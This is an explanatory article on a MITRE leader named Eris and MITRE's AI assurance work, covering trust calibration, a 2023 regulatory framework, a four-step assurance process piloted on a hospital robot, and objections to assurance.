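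An invented example shows how this can block a useful tool. Suppose doctors reading scans without AI miss 50 cancers. With AI they catch 30 of those but miss 10 that they would have caught alone, so the total falls from 50 to 30. Patients as a group are better off. But if the hospital's managers expect lawsuits over the 10 new misses, and count each as four times as bad as a caught cancer is good, they see a gain of 30 and a loss of 40 and reject the tool, even if they believe every accuracy figure. A poll question about whether AI is safe and secure would not pick up this reason for refusing it, and a campaign to raise public trust might not remove it.

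## What did Eris say and write about making AI trustworthy?

Eris said that AI has to meet a long list of conditions, and that meeting them would help people calibrate their trust, or trust a system about as much as it deserves. The quotations come from Computerworld's autumn 2023 story on the second survey, *With AI, there's a trust gap based on gender, age*. Eris also co-wrote papers on regulating AI (2023) and on an engineering process for AI assurance (2024), and a response to the US government on AI research (2025). These three documents present MITRE's positions and don't show which author wrote what, so only the quotations here can be attributed to Eris alone.

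### The conditions

Eris described AI assurance as getting the maximum value from AI while protecting society from harm. A system has to meet expectations for technical, data and scientific integrity. For a tool that reads medical scans, this might mean sound software, correctly labeled training scans and an honest study of its accuracy. The system also has to produce "desired and reliably effective outcomes". Eris said of meeting both requirements that "this alone does not provide AI assurance".

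The system also has to allow organizational oversight, so that a hospital, for example, can monitor the tool and switch it off. It has to be safe and secure, and it should empower people and help them achieve their goals, which for Eris "means being interpretable by and answerable to those it empowers". A doctor should be able to find out why the tool marked a shadow as a tumor. It is less clear what being answerable would involve, because software can't answer for a mistake as a person can, and Eris did not say who should answer for it. Finally, AI should protect privacy, address inequities that its use might cause, and serve humanity's interests in line with human values, ethics, rights and social norms.

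Eris introduced this list with "From our perspective", and it seems to be MITRE's rather than a personal theory. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) sorts the concepts in existing assurance frameworks into 11 categories and 66 more specific needs. Ten of the categories, including "integrity enabled", "governable" and "human empowered", closely match conditions that Eris named. The paper is based on material available in early to mid 2023, shortly before Eris spoke to Computerworld. Eris is not one of its four authors.

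### Calibrating trust

Eris said that meeting the conditions would leave people "better positioned to calibrate their trust in useful technologies". Calibrating trust can mean lowering it. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of both chest and bone scans correctly, while an AI tool is right on 95% of chest scans but only 60% of bone scans. With equal numbers of each, a doctor who always follows the tool will be right 77.5% of the time, which is worse than ignoring it. A doctor who follows it only on chest scans will be right 87.5% of the time, so a warning about bone scans would lower the doctor's trust in the tool and improve the results.

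By this standard, the fall in the share of Americans who called AI safe and secure isn't necessarily bad news, because the surveys did not compare people's trust with how well any system worked.

MITRE's institutional aim is less careful than Eris's. Its undated web page, *AI Assurance*, presents Americans' concerns as a "trust gap" to address and promises greater confidence in AI. Raising confidence fits Eris's aim when people underrate a good system but conflicts with it when they overrate a bad one. The 2024 paper is closer to Eris's position. It aims for "an appropriate level of trust" and acknowledges that some people may still find the remaining risk too high. But it also gives the laboratory the goal of increasing AI adoption, and an honest assessment will sometimes reduce it.

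### Regulating AI by how people use it

MITRE published *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* in June 2023. Its five authors are, in order, Charles Clancy, Douglas Robbins, Eris, Lashon Booker and Katie Enos. Clancy alone signed the newspaper version, *A sensible approach to AI regulation* (2023). The paper's author notes list Eris as managing director, so Eris had that title before the July 2023 survey.

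Clancy, Robbins and colleagues make 13 recommendations, grouped by how people use AI. Seven concern AI as a component of a larger system, such as software that allocates capacity in a 5G network. Clancy and colleagues want such components to meet both ordinary software requirements and AI-specific ones. They also want regulators to consider how components interact, since bad interactions cause accidents in complex software more often than the failure of a single part does.

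Before deployment, the developer would have to produce an assurance case, a documented argument that a system has certain critical properties in a given context. It contains explicit claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. For a machine learning system, the developer might state which inputs it can handle, how well it performs on them, and how it will detect inputs it can't handle and raise an alert. Developers would have to do more than publish test scores. But whoever writes the case is trying to persuade, and may not look hard for evidence against it.

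Three recommendations concern AI that augments people, including criminals and propagandists. In these cases, the authors would hold the person responsible. They recommend that AI systems keep records showing who misused them, that penalties rise with the harm, and that outside monitors be able to spot misuse as it happens.

The last three concern AI that pursues goals on its own, which the authors considered a less urgent risk than people misusing AI. They reasoned that a malicious AI has to attack through the same interfaces and weaknesses as a human hacker, so strengthening critical infrastructure protects against both. That is sensible, but it does little about a system whose operators have already given it access. They also asked for more federal money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and for rules similar to the biosafety levels of biology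 laboratories to govern risky AI experiments.

Clancy and colleagues opposed a single federal AI agency. They wanted existing regulators to extend their own rules to cover AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration could extend its rules for software used as a medical device. Existing regulators know their industries, though Clancy and colleagues admit that the regulators would need more expertise in AI. The approach works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which the same person may use for medical, legal and financial questions.

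The authors also opposed limits on access to computing power, partly because new methods reduce the need for it. They cite LoRA, a technique for adapting an already trained model with little computing power. LoRA doesn't reduce the computing power needed for the original training, so it is weak evidence against limits on large training runs. Their other objection, that such limits would be very hard to enforce worldwide, is stronger.

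### The four-step process

A year later, *AI Assurance* (2024), by Robbins, Eris, Ariel Kapusta, Booker and Paul Ward, described how a team could carry out the work. The team records its work in an assurance plan, which covers what the system is for, its risks, who is responsible for what, and how to test, monitor and change it. The team should finish the process before deployment, repeat it until the system reaches the desired level of assurance, and return to it when something important changes.

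MITRE tried the process in five pilot studies. The paper describes only one in detail, a study of a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

**Discover assurance needs.** The team studies the problem, the proposed AI, its surroundings and foreseeable misuse, and writes testable requirements. For the robot, the needs went beyond physical safety. Patients and clinicians had to accept it, so it should not waste their time.

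**Characterize and prioritize risks.** The team estimates each risk's severity and likelihood, and ranks the risks by their importance to the task. The two hazards that stood out were that the robot might identify the wrong patient, which could put readings in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment, and that it might get lost and delay care. The team expected it to get lost often.

To **evaluate risks**, testers measure them in the algorithm, in the whole system, with users and in real settings. Early in development, they may just watch people try a paper prototype. Evaluation of the robot supported the team's estimates for both hazards.

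To manage risks, the team reduces, avoids, shares or transfers each one, records what remains, and tests again. It redesigned the robot's software so that several unlikely, independent failures would have to happen together before the robot misidentified a patient. It also added a separate check on the robot's location that worked like indoor GPS.

The team then repeated the process and found 58 relevant risks in the completed system. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, it concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though some components could still improve. It wrote plans for monitoring and changing the robot in service but did not carry them out, so the pilot did not test the part of the process that follows deployment.

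Robbins and colleagues do not report the number of trials, the failure rates or the threshold for "adequately controlled", so a reader cannot check the conclusion. The claim about independent failures matters most. If three checks each fail once in 100 visits and are independent, all three will fail together once in a million visits. But if a single cause, such as two patients swapping beds, makes all three fail once in 10,000 visits, the risk is about a hundred times higher.

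### What can anyone measure?

The robot's two main hazards are fairly easy to count. Most of Eris's conditions combine something that testers can measure with something that people have to decide:

| Condition | Testers can measure | People have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, data and scientific integrity | Software faults, wrong labels, failed replications | Whether the data suit the purpose |
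| Reliable outcomes | Error rates on a defined task | Which outcomes to want, and how many errors to accept |
| Organizational oversight | Whether logs and shutdown controls work | Who should have the authority to use them |
| Safety and security | Accidents and successful attacks in tests | How much risk is acceptable |
| Empowerment and interpretability | How well people perform with the system and predict its errors | Whose goals count |
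| Answerability | Whether people can appeal and get an error corrected | Who should bear the blame |
| Privacy | How much personal data an attacker can recover | How much exposure the benefits justify |
| Equity | Differences in error rates between groups | Which differences are unfair |
| Human values | What people say they value | Which values should prevail when they conflict |

Even the measurable parts can take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the robot picks the wrong patient less than once in 10,000 visits, testers would need about 30,000 visits in a row without a mistake. Few hospitals could wait for that, so the team has to rely partly on its understanding of the design.

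Measurement alone can't show whether an AI system is equitable either, because somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and an AI test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. The error rates are equal, but a positive result is correct 69% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second.

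The 2024 process narrows the gap mainly by making people write down their judgments. The plan names who approves each activity and states the remaining risk, so a hospital or regulator can see a decision and dispute it. But the process doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that standards are still needed to match the level of assurance to the stakes.

They also say that every requirement must be testable, but report from the pilots that some concerns have no suitable metric. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the task, which limited the validity of the system's outputs. A team that can't test for such a problem may leave it out of the plan or measure something easier instead, such as minutes wasted rather than patients' acceptance of a robot. It would be safer to keep the problem in the plan as an open matter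 for judgment.

### Objections to assurance

A list this broad can mean different things to different people. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents, often found definitions missing or inconsistent, and wrote a common glossary in response. Ward, Stanley and three others then gave guidance on the first step of the assurance process in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (2024). Shared definitions should reduce misunderstandings, but Ward and colleagues also note that the goals of assurance can conflict. A team that agrees on what privacy means can still disagree about how much of it to give up for accuracy.

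Another objection concerns the assurers themselves. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* warns that even rigorous evaluations may fall short if people doubt the evaluators' impartiality, competence or professionalism. This applies to MITRE, which wrote the process and ran the pilots that tested it. When MITRE's assurance laboratory opened, Miles Thompson, who leads its assurance solutions, told FedScoop that the company would now provide this work "as a service". Eris was third of five authors on *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Garris, Robbins and colleagues, 2025), which urged the government to fund assurance research. The full text, MITRE (2025), organizes that research around the same four steps and proposes a network of assurance labs for individual sectors.

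The 2024 paper offers a partial reply, since it separates the roles of developers, testers and regulators and calls for independent testing in government purchases. But it sets no standard for judging whether the testers are competent or impartial.

David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which like MITRE runs federally funded research centers, argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI. Much of Eris's account would hold without the word, because a team can ask whether the evidence justifies using a system for a particular task. It would lose the idea of calibration, which depends on what users believe as well as on what the system does. MITRE's laboratory has software that records how people respond to an AI system, so researchers there could compare how far people rely on a system with how often it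 is right. Robbins and colleagues report no such comparison from the pilots, so there is no evidence yet that the process achieves the aim Eris gave for assurance.
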